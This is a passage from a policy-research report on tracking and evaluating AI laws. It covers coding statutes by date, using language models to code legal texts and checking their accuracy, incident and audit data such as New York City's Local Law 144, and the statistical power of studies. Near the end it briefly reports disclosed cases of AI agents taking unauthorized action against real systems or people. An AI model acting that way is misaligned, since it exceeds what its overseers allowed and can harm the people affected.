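Illinois will move ahead in 2028 because its framework and audit duties both start on 1 January. The auditor will check whether a developer follows the rules on frameworks, including whether it keeps to its own framework. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer with modest commitments could pass more easily than one with ambitious commitments. A score of 6 would therefore show that Illinois has more kinds of duty, but would be weak evidence that the state demands safer models.

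### Laws that change before they start

Most pandemic orders took effect within days, so Oxford's coders could count a measure from its first day in force and lose little. AI laws can wait years to take effect, and legislators may rewrite them in the meantime. Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, is the clearest case:

| Date | Status | Scheduled start | Duties in force |
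|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 2024 act signed | February 2026 | None |
| End of 2025 | 2024 act delayed | 30 June 2026 | None |
| End of May 2026 | Replacement signed on 14 May | 1 January 2027 | None |
| 1 January 2027 | Replacement in force, unless a court delays it | – | Transparency, disclosure and record-keeping |

The Colorado AI Act was originally due to take effect in February 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law that replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

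A tracker that recorded only duties in force would score Colorado zero throughout this period. That score would be correct for someone who wants to know what companies had to do, but it would leave out that for two years companies had reason to prepare for a duty of reasonable care and yearly impact assessments, both of which the replacement dropped. A tracker that recorded only enacted laws would show Colorado as having a strong law, even though that law never took effect.

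Some trackers lag behind such changes. On 16 July 2026 the website AI Law Tracker still listed Colorado's 2024 act as enacted, but gave the start date of the act that replaced it. The site reported that it had rechecked 1,287 of its 1,288 laws.

The same page gave 2 August 2026 as the date for the EU AI Act's main obligations. This was still correct on 16 July, but an amendment that took effect eleven days later postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for hiring software, for example, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The Colorado entry was already wrong when the site displayed it, and more careful coding would have prevented the mistake, whereas only an update could fix the EU entry.

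When a team updates such an entry, it should keep the old one. A researcher may want to know why a company bought compliance software in early 2026, when the EU's rules on hiring software were still due to apply that August. If the dataset showed only the current date, December 2027, the purchase would look oddly early. Each record therefore needs both the date the rule applies and the date lawmakers set that schedule.

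It also helps to record a law's status separately from its start date. A law can be proposed, passed by the legislature, signed, in force, suspended by a court or repealed. A delay changes only the start date, because the law is still enacted.

### Fields for a daily dataset

A jurisdiction-day dataset of AI rules would need an event record for each duty, with a new version whenever lawmakers change it. The Illinois audit duty shows what a record might contain:

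| Field | Entry for the Illinois audit duty |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction and level of government | Illinois, state |
| Source | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, section 10(d), with an archived copy |
| Duty | Hire an independent auditor every year |
| Who must act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
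| Who receives the result | The public, the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Legal force | Binding law |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |
| Status and date of the latest change | Signed, 6 July 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later |
| End date | None |
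| Earlier versions | Any previous wording or start date, and when it changed |
| Result of search | Rule found |
| Quality check | Names of both coders, their separate codes and notes on any doubts |

Many of these fields have counterparts in the codebook of Schwab and colleagues. The main additions are the history of earlier versions and the second coder's separate answer. When a completed search does not find a duty, the record would contain the jurisdiction, the type of duty, the search date and the code for a confirmed absence.

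Digital Policy Alert already records some of this information. Its entry *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* covers only the audit duty and classifies it by policy area, type of rule, regulated activity and level of government. Another entry covers a different duty in the same law and includes a dated timeline from January 2025 to the legislature's final vote on 29 May 2026.

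Coders should take dates from official records, because secondary sources can disagree. Latham & Watkins dates the governor's signature to 7 July, while the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and KPMG date it to 6 July. In a daily dataset, the two dates would produce different codes for 6 July, though one day hardly matters for a law that starts in 2027.

The daily data produced from these event records would show, for each jurisdiction, day and type of duty, the code in force, the next scheduled change and whether anyone had completed a search. Twenty types of duty in fifty states would produce 365,000 entries a year, but nearly all the human work would go into the event records.

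The daily values also have to show which government made a rule. Schwab and colleagues list France and Germany twice, once for their own rules and once for the EU law that applies there, much as Oxford published separate versions for different levels of government. All three American state frontier laws allow a developer to meet the incident reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. If a state designated one, companies could start following different rules while the values coded for the state's law stayed the same. The event record therefore needs one more field for other ways to comply.

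## Using language models to code laws

Coding every duty in every AI law takes a lot of reading. The Oxford pandemic tracker relied on more than 1,500 volunteers, and its team wrote in 2021 that purely automated methods had not given comparable results. Schwab's five researchers needed more than seven weeks for twenty jurisdictions. By late July 2026, NCSL had listed more than 1,300 AI bills for the year in the United States alone.

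Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this reading cheaply. In one test described below, a model compared 101 pairs of drug rules for about ten cents. Finding out how many of the codes they assign are wrong is harder.

### From a statute to a code

A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. **Collect the text.** Software downloads the final version of a law, archives a copy and splits long laws into sections.
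2. **Write the prompt.** The prompt contains the codebook, with its definitions, permitted answers and rules for difficult cases.
3. **Extract a quotation.** The model returns the passage that supports its answer, word for word.
4. **Score.** The model picks a code from the permitted list and gives a reason.
5. **Check a sample.** People code some of the same documents, and the team compares the results.

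For California's duty to report critical safety incidents, for example, the prompt would contain a strictness scale from 0 to 3. The model should return a score of 2 and quote the sentence that sets the 15-day deadline.

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute published a detailed prompt of this kind. They used it in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* to extract activities from policy documents and sort them into 15 categories. For each activity, the model had to return a page number, a quotation of up to three sentences, exactly one category and a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.6, the model also had to flag the case as ambiguous and name the next best category.

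Software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one occurs in the law, but only a reader can tell whether a genuine quotation supports the code. The confidence score also needs testing, because a model can return a high score with a wrong answer. Semitsu and colleagues did not evaluate this extraction step.

Some teams check far more than a sample of a model's work. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied which of 24 AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge in public. A model screened 13,999 search results, and a person made the final decision on each document, leaving 539 documents. Software then found passages containing AI keywords, a model coded them, and people reviewed all 4,800 combinations of company and risk. This is much less work than reading every document in full, but passages without the keywords never reached the model. A tracker of laws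 would have the same problem with statutes that regulate "automated decisions" and never mention AI.

### Mapping a thousand documents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, has used a model to code the whole of AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reports the initial pilot, which covered more than 950 documents. According to CSET, which took part, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code the rest. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 performed best in the comparison, which covered cost and agreement.

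Six documents are enough to reject a poor model but too few to measure how well a good one handles rare subjects. In the later results, only 38 of 684 US federal documents, about one in eighteen, covered the risk of exposing people to toxic content. A set of six would probably include none, so nobody could tell whether the models recognized the subject.

By April 2026 the mapping had grown to more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The codes cover risks, the organizations involved, industry sectors, stages in the life of an AI system, legislative status and the type of system. For risks, the model picks one of three scores:

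| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The document does not mention the risk |
| 2 | It mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures |
| 3 | It describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more |

An earlier version of the scale had five points, and the team shortened it to make scores more reliable, according to a newsletter's summary of the April report (learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*). A shorter scale leaves fewer borderline cases but records less detail. For instance, a score of 3 does not distinguish a statute from a proposal, and Hung and colleagues included both in their analysis.

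The model's main known fault is that it overstates which risks documents cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that this tends to happen with documents that contain governance-related language, and advises users to treat the scores as broad patterns. One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that the arrangements for controlling AI break down. Most laws set up some arrangement of this kind, so a careless coder could credit nearly all of them with covering the risk. Under the rubric, a document therefore counts only if it describes how such arrangements might fail. Governance failure is still among the five risks most often coded as covered, and it is unclear how many of those documents actually cover it.

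Even a low rate of false positives can make the figures for rare subjects very inaccurate. Suppose the model caught every document on toxic content but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. Then 34 of the 38 documents it flagged would be mistakes. The same error rate would matter much less for security weaknesses in AI systems, which the model found in 332 of the 684 documents.

The newsletter reports that the model can also miss sectors, because its sector codes depend heavily on whether a document names the sector. This could affect one of Hung's main findings, that fewer than 30 percent of the documents on any broad area of risk mention finance, although experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. A document about credit decisions that never used the word "finance" might not be counted as mentioning it.

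Hung and colleagues list their reliance on the model's codes as a limitation and call for more extensive validation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses spot-checks to correct the system and says a systematic validation study is under way.

### Five models, five sets of scores

The choice of model can change the results. Semitsu and colleagues paired the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents, including South Korea's AI law and the White House's 2025 action plan. Five models, given the same prompts and settings, scored how similar each pair was in each of the 15 categories, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

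The scores depended substantially on the model. The models disagreed most about measures that help people identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 were especially far apart.

Semitsu and colleagues then asked three AI safety researchers to score two of the nine pairs. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by one to two points on average, a large gap on a six-value scale. Semitsu and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts, which had no detailed scoring rules or worked examples. The five models were also weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, so the gap might now be smaller.

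The paper describes agreement among the three researchers as high, but the test made it easy for them to agree. They worked from lists of extracted activities and from summaries and comparisons that a model had already written, rather than reading the original documents from scratch. Even so, their scores for how closely the British agenda and the American plan matched on security were 0, 2 and 3.

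One model, ChatGPT-5.2, extracted the activities in advance and all five worked from its lists, so all five missed any activity that it missed. The results therefore do not show how well models extract duties from a law.

### How far legal experts agree

When a model disagrees with a lawyer, it helps to know how often lawyers disagree with each other. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement between lawyers. The team used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the EU's AI Act. The team told the model to make about a third of the systems comply and the rest break the rules in some way.

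Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts, with three people scoring each excerpt from 1 (very low probability that the system complied) to 5 (very high probability). They applied a law to a company's documents, which differs from coding what the law requires, but both tasks depend on how people interpret legal text.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

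alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average gap between scores that different people gave to the same excerpt. Expected disagreement is the average gap between any two scores picked at random from the whole set. As with Cohen's kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa compares two coders, while alpha works for any number of them, even if some scores are missing. Alpha can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

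The legal experts' alpha was 0.651. By a common rule of thumb, researchers want at least 0.8 and accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Random pairs of the 360 scores have an average squared difference of about 4.4. If alpha was calculated from squared differences, as in one common version, 0.651 implies an average of about 1.5 for scores of the same excerpt, so two experts typically differed by a little more than one point out of five.

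Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who scored much lower than the others and one who scored much higher. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept these two coders' scores, because dropping coders after seeing the results can make agreement look better than it was. Sometimes the experts reached opposite conclusions. For example, they gave one credit-scoring system a 1, a 5 and a 5 for its compliance with the article on risk management.

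Ten models then scored the same excerpts, and the team compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. Agreement was measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, and it ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score was within one point of the median for 113 of the 120 excerpts.

The figures 0.863 and 0.651 don't show that Gemini was a better judge than the lawyers. They are different statistics and measure agreement with different things. The median filters out one person's unusual opinion, so it is easier to match than an individual expert. For the credit-scoring system, the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would get full marks even though one expert thought the system very probably broke the law. A model also wrote all the excerpts, which may have made them easier for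 other models to judge than real company documents.

### Finding that a rule does not exist

Models are less reliable at coding confirmed absences. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 pairs of American and European drug guidance texts. In each pair, the two regulators agreed, diverged, or one of them was silent. They diverge on gene therapy, for example, where the American regulator recommends following patients for 15 years and the European one decides the period case by case.

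Claude Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model, had an average F1 score of 0.83 across the three answers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or flags wrong ones. Haiku scored 0.905 for agreement but only 0.778 for silence. An older type of program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, scored 0.025 for silence because it had no answer that meant "not covered".

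Two people coding the same pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.85, although neither had formal credentials in drug regulation. The model was less consistent, with a kappa of 0.542 in a test-retest check on 36 pairs.

The task was also easier than a tracker's because the researchers had already found the two texts to compare. A tracker would first have to complete a search, and the model can only code what that search returns. Wu and colleagues searched both regulators' guidance exhaustively and still regard their labels for silence as uncertain.

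Models can also give an answer where an expert would leave a blank. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) describes a test in which a model sorted 138 uses of AI by risk level and matched the experts on 90 percent of them. The experts found too little information to classify the other 14, but the model labeled them all low risk. In a tracker, the same mistake would record missing information as the absence of a rule. The prompt should offer "not enough information" as a separate answer, and the team should test whether the model uses it.

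### Why agreement between models proves little

Semitsu and colleagues recommend using several models and taking a majority vote. If the models make unrelated mistakes, three that are each right 90 percent of the time would produce a correct majority 97 percent of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 90 percent of the time, even though the models agree on every document.

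Different models are likely to make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and receive the same prompt. If the codebook doesn't say whether a duty to "notify users" counts as incident reporting, every model might code it wrong in the same way. Disagreement between models is therefore more informative than agreement, since it shows which documents a person should check.

Human coders and models can both rely on an outdated text, and both can be consistently lenient or harsh. In AIReg-Bench, one expert scored excerpts 0.6 points too high on average and another 0.9 too low, while o3 mini scored 0.7 too high. Asking GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, for "harsh" and "critical" answers made it less lenient, but its scores became less accurate by the other measures.

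People who work with a model can also adopt its errors. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports an experiment in which experts sorted texts by topic with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions sped up the work but made the experts more likely to choose the model's answers. Reviewers who see the model's answer while checking codes run the same risk.

### What a validation sample needs

The safest way to test a model's coding is to have at least two qualified people code a sample of documents from the original text, without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They then settle their disagreements and compare the result with the model's codes. If they often disagree with each other about a field, the team should rewrite that field's definition before attributing errors to the model.

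The sample should not include any documents that the team used to write or improve the prompt, because the model will look better on those than on new ones. It also has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of a random sample of 200 documents, the true rate is probably between 2 and 8 percent. A sample of six would be too small, since a model with a 5 percent error rate would get all six right about three times in four.

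Rare subjects need a different approach, because a random sample of 200 federal documents would include only about eleven that the model had flagged for toxic content. A team could instead check all 38 flagged documents and a random 300 of the 646 unflagged ones. If reviewers found no missed cases among the 300, the model probably missed no more than about six of the 646.

With such a sample, researchers can correct the totals:

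true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the proportion of relevant documents the model flags, and the false alarm rate is the proportion of irrelevant ones it flags. The model flagged 48.5 percent of federal documents for security weaknesses. If its hit rate were 90 percent and its false alarm rate 5 percent, the true share would be about 51 percent. Correcting the total this way does not show which documents the model miscoded, so a lawmaker looking up a single statute still needs someone to check that entry.

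Error rates should also be measured separately for each language and type of document. AGORA is mostly in English, so a good result there is weak evidence of how well a model would code a decree in Arabic or Korean. Semitsu's team wrote its prompts and got its results in Japanese, but did not test whether another language would have changed the scores.

The team has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Otherwise, an apparent rise in strict laws could come from a new model that gives more 3s. The team can recode the older documents with the new model and keep both sets of codes, so users can tell changes in the law from changes in the coding.

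## Measuring the outcomes AI rules are meant to change

Governments disagreed about closing schools in 2020, but they all wanted fewer people to die. Most published daily death counts, so a researcher could use the same measure to judge a curfew in one country and a ban on gatherings in another. The counts had faults, but they measured the outcome the policies were meant to change.

AI rules do not share a common intended outcome. New York City regulates hiring tools to reduce discrimination, and the EU requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines to prevent deception. American states pass companion chatbot laws to protect children and frontier-model laws to prevent catastrophes, while Japan's AI law promotes research and use. The same result can count as success under one aim and failure under another. If employers respond to a hiring law by giving up their software, biased software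 does less damage, but AI adoption falls.

Researchers have five main kinds of data to choose from:

| Measure | Who collects it | How often | By jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Independent editors; the OECD | Continuously | Mostly worldwide totals |
| Mandatory incident reports | Government agencies | When an incident occurs | Yes |
| Company disclosures | Companies publish them; researchers score them | With each new model, or yearly | By company |
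| Complaints and penalties | The enforcing agency | As they arise | Yes |
| Adoption and investment | Survey firms and research institutes | Usually yearly | By country or region |

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, an open repository launched in 2020, documents cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also shows a sharp rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month.

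The OECD's figures are much higher because software collects incidents from news sources in many languages. At the AI Incident Database, human editors check each submission against a set threshold of AI involvement. Stanford HAI considers the database's records more reliable, but the database adds cases more slowly and leans toward English-language media and prominent stories.

Neither trend shows by itself that AI is becoming more harmful. The number of recorded incidents has three parts:

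recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

The AI Incident Database's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and editors recorded the same share of harms, harms per use fell by 22 percent (1.55 / 2 = 0.78). If use and harms per use both stayed the same, the whole rise came from more thorough reporting. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to wider deployment. Press attention also affects the count, because the database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth 2026, TIME). Once AI failures become a popular subject, journalists cover cases they would have ignored before.

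A survey by the consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index gives some evidence on harm that doesn't depend on the news. It asked business leaders about incidents in their own organizations. The share reporting any was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. Incidents may have become more frequent in the same small group of companies, or those companies may have become better at noticing them.

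The totals also mix very different harms. Stanford HAI describes three cases from 2025: the chatbot Grok praising Hitler, swindlers using deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong, and fake websites copying a bankrupt American fabric retailer. A law on hiring tools would not have prevented any of these, so an analyst studying such a law would have to pick out the relevant incidents, which might leave only a handful per state.

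Assigning incidents to places is difficult too. Grok's posts spread across a platform with users in many countries, so a coder could assign the incident to the company's home state, the places where people read the posts, or both. The choice would affect which jurisdiction's rules were judged to have failed.

The database's editors work slowly and are still adding incidents from past years, so the data may show fewer incidents in the latest months than occurred. This could make a rule that took effect last month seem to have lowered the number of incidents immediately. Researchers can reduce this problem by leaving out the latest months and saving the version of the data they used.

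These databases contain even less about what happened after an incident. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected one media article for each of 9,705 entries in three repositories and used a language model to extract how companies, courts and others had responded. They could classify 6,893 of the entries. The results cover reported responses such as lawsuits, restrictions and promises, but not whether anyone kept the promises or whether the harm stopped.

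### Incidents that companies must report

Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as those on frontier models, should make incident records less dependent on journalists. But these laws also raise the number of recorded incidents, which people may use to judge the laws themselves.

Suppose that two states each have 40 serious incidents a year and that the press finds out about 10 in each. State A then passes a law that makes companies more careful, so its incidents fall to 30. The law also requires companies to report incidents, and they report 24 of the 30:

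| | Incidents that happened | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|
| State A before the law | 40 | 10 |
| State A after the law | 30 | 24 |
| State B in both years | 40 | 10 |

The law prevented a quarter of the incidents, but the number recorded more than doubled. Pandemic researchers had the same problem with testing, which seemed to raise infections because it detected more of them.

An analyst could instead compare State A's reports only with its own reports from later years, once companies are used to reporting. Using press reports for both states would also help, although news stories based on official reports could still inflate State A's figure. Harms that would become known anyway, such as deaths, are safer to count, but there are fewer of them.

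A low incident count can also be misleading. Schwab and colleagues cite research that compared California's frontier law with the EU's AI Act and found several gaps in incident reporting. Companies don't have to report near misses, and the rules provide no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A developer could therefore have the same minor failure a hundred times without raising the official count.

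### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they publish about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Companies disclose least about training data, computing power and the effects of models after release.

This index suits disclosure laws because it measures roughly what they require. It is a poor measure of safety, since a company that published a detailed report on a dangerous model could score better than one that published little about a safe model. Comparing jurisdictions is also hard, because a report that a developer publishes to comply with California's law is available everywhere.

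Test results would be more informative if companies all reported the same tests. For the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI compared what the developers of seven popular models had reported. Nearly all gave results on common tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. Most results were missing for tests of safety, fairness and similar qualities, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of these tests. The developers do run their own safety tests, but outsiders can't compare the results when each company chooses different tests.

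### Local Law 144 and the problem of measuring compliance

Researchers need to know whether anyone followed a rule before asking whether it changed an outcome. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is probably the best-studied example. Employers who use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

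The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum.

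Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) was an early attempt to measure compliance. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. Two companies could use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

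Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 267 the law covered. If it covered 20, the compliance rate was 70 percent, and if it covered 200, the rate was 7 percent.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. A poor ratio could help someone sue the employer, so published audits are probably more favorable than unpublished ones.

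Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The city kept no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result differs from the earlier figure, but both can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53 percent.

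Even these ratios were uncertain, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 40 of 100 women advanced, that men advanced at a rate of 0.5, and that 25 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women, the women's rate would be between 40/125, if none of them advanced, and 65/125, if all did, so the impact ratio would be between 0.64 and 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios would be below 0.8. That share dropped to 28 percent when they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

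### Complaints and penalties

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the department had no expertise in AI and had received no new resources for the task. Few complaints could mean that employers were complying, or that applicants didn't know software had screened them or didn't know where to complain.

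The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools during that period, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline. The hotline misrouted 75 percent of their calls, which never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

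The number of problems found also depended on who did the review. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Both reviews missed employers that had published nothing, because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law, so it has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it. The department declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. The state's auditors said the law allows the department to look for violations this way, but Wright and colleagues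 had written that it gives the department no such powers.

By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also had more money and staff, and that algorithmic decisions were among its early priorities. Hoodline reports that a bill in the city council would create an office with an online portal for complaints. If complaints and penalties rise in 2027, the most likely explanation is that the city is looking harder for violations, not that employers are complying less. Repeating the 2023 website search with the same employers would be a better test of compliance, because its results don't depend on the department's staffing.

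Even full compliance wouldn't show that discrimination had fallen, because the city did not require employers to publish impact ratios before July 2023, so there is no baseline. Other places don't produce matching figures either. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and Connecticut will require notices about such tools from October 2027, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but neither law requires employers to publish bias audits. To compare cities and states, researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and see which ones advance.

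### Adoption and investment

Critics often warn that AI rules will slow innovation, and measuring adoption is one way to check. Local Law 144 seems to have discouraged some adoption. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether because of the law, though the city had not penalized anyone. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools widely but not for jobs in New York City.

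That helped applicants if the recruiters who replaced the software were less biased than it was, and hurt them if they were more biased. Adoption data alone can't show which happened, and no law requires employers to publish figures on bias among human reviewers.

Most published figures are also too coarse for evaluating a city or state law. The AI Index survey groups companies into regions such as North America and Europe, and leaves out China. In its 2025 results, 41 percent of respondents named uncertainty about regulation as an obstacle to responsible AI work. But a company can be uncertain because a state has passed a vague rule or because the state has not decided whether to pass one.

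Investment figures are usually available by country, but they tend to count investment in the country where a company is based, while AI rules often apply where it sells. The EU's AI Act applies to American developers that serve European customers. If the Act discouraged one of them from building a product, that could lower American investment figures.

### Harms too rare to count

Frontier-model laws are meant to prevent events that may never happen even without a law. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2 percent a year and a law halved it, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise from 82 percent to 90 percent. Such a decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the law had worked.

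Evaluators have to use intermediate measures instead, which track steps between the rule and the harm. For a law that requires safety frameworks, they could ask whether developers published them, tested models as promised, found dangerous abilities, and delayed or changed a release as a result. Pandemic researchers similarly used phone data to check whether people stayed home after a lockdown order.

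These measures are better at showing that a rule has failed than that it has worked. If developers test their models exactly as they did before a law on testing, the law has probably not reduced the risk. If they test more, the risk may have fallen, but only if the tests detect the dangers that matter and developers act on the results.

Test results also depend on the conditions. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several frontier models received ratings of "good" or "very good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI. All the models did worse when testers tried to get around their safeguards. A regulator that recorded only the first result would overestimate how safely the models would respond to someone planning an attack.

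Near misses may be the most useful intermediate measure because they are more common than disasters and involve some of the same failures. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. Schwab and colleagues cite these cases, along with similar disclosures by two developers. To calculate a rate and compare it from year to year, testers would also have to publish how many runs had no such cases and keep the tests similar.

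Companies may also learn to improve the measure without improving safety. Wright and colleagues point out that, in air pollution control, researchers have found false data from both regulated firms and the outside auditors who checked them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire their own auditors. If the state wants to use the audit results as evidence of safety, it should have someone else repeat a random sample of the audits.

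## Estimating the effect of an AI rule

Evaluating an AI law requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, even when the dates are accurate and the outcome is measured well. Pandemic researchers often made such estimates by comparing places over time, and the obvious approach for AI laws is to do the same.

The method works only if enough places have the rule, enough lack it, and the outcome was already following similar trends in both groups. Companies must not change their products before the date the analyst uses. The rule must not affect places that lack it, and nothing else that affects the outcome should start at the same time. Most AI laws fail at least one of these conditions.

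### How many incidents a study would need

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025. Even if all of them had happened in the United States and been spread evenly across the 50 states, each state would have had about 7, and five states with a new law would together have had about 36.

That number would vary from year to year by chance alone. When incidents are independent, the standard deviation of a yearly count is roughly its square root, which is 6 here. A year with anywhere from 24 to 48 incidents would therefore be ordinary. A law that prevented a fifth of all incidents would lower the expected count from 36 to 29, a drop of about one standard deviation.

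A study would also have to compare two such counts, one from before the law and one from after it, and both vary. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, it would detect the 20 percent fall only about one time in seven. It would most likely find "no significant effect", even though the law worked.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, the usual target, a study would need about 350 incidents in the five states in the year before the law, almost as many as the database recorded worldwide. At 36 incidents a year, researchers would need about ten years of data on each side of the law, by which time many other states might have copied it. With only one year on each side, the law would have to prevent nearly 60 percent of incidents for the study to have the same chance of detecting the fall.

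The effect would be harder to detect in real data. A law on hiring tools or chatbots can prevent only some kinds of incident, and one news story can prompt reports of several similar cases, which makes the counts vary by more than their square root.

Studies of whole countries can have the same weakness. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examined whether employment grew more slowly in countries with more AI hiring. Even in the best case, the regression could reliably detect only employment effects larger than any documented for earlier waves of automation.

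### Which states have the rule

Only three states had companion chatbot laws in effect by September 2026, and California's is the only frontier-model law that applies so far. Defining the rule more broadly leaves too few states without it. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that at least 40 states passed an AI law between 2020 and 2025. A study of "having any AI law" would therefore have at most ten states for comparison, and the laws in the other states would have little in common beyond being about AI.

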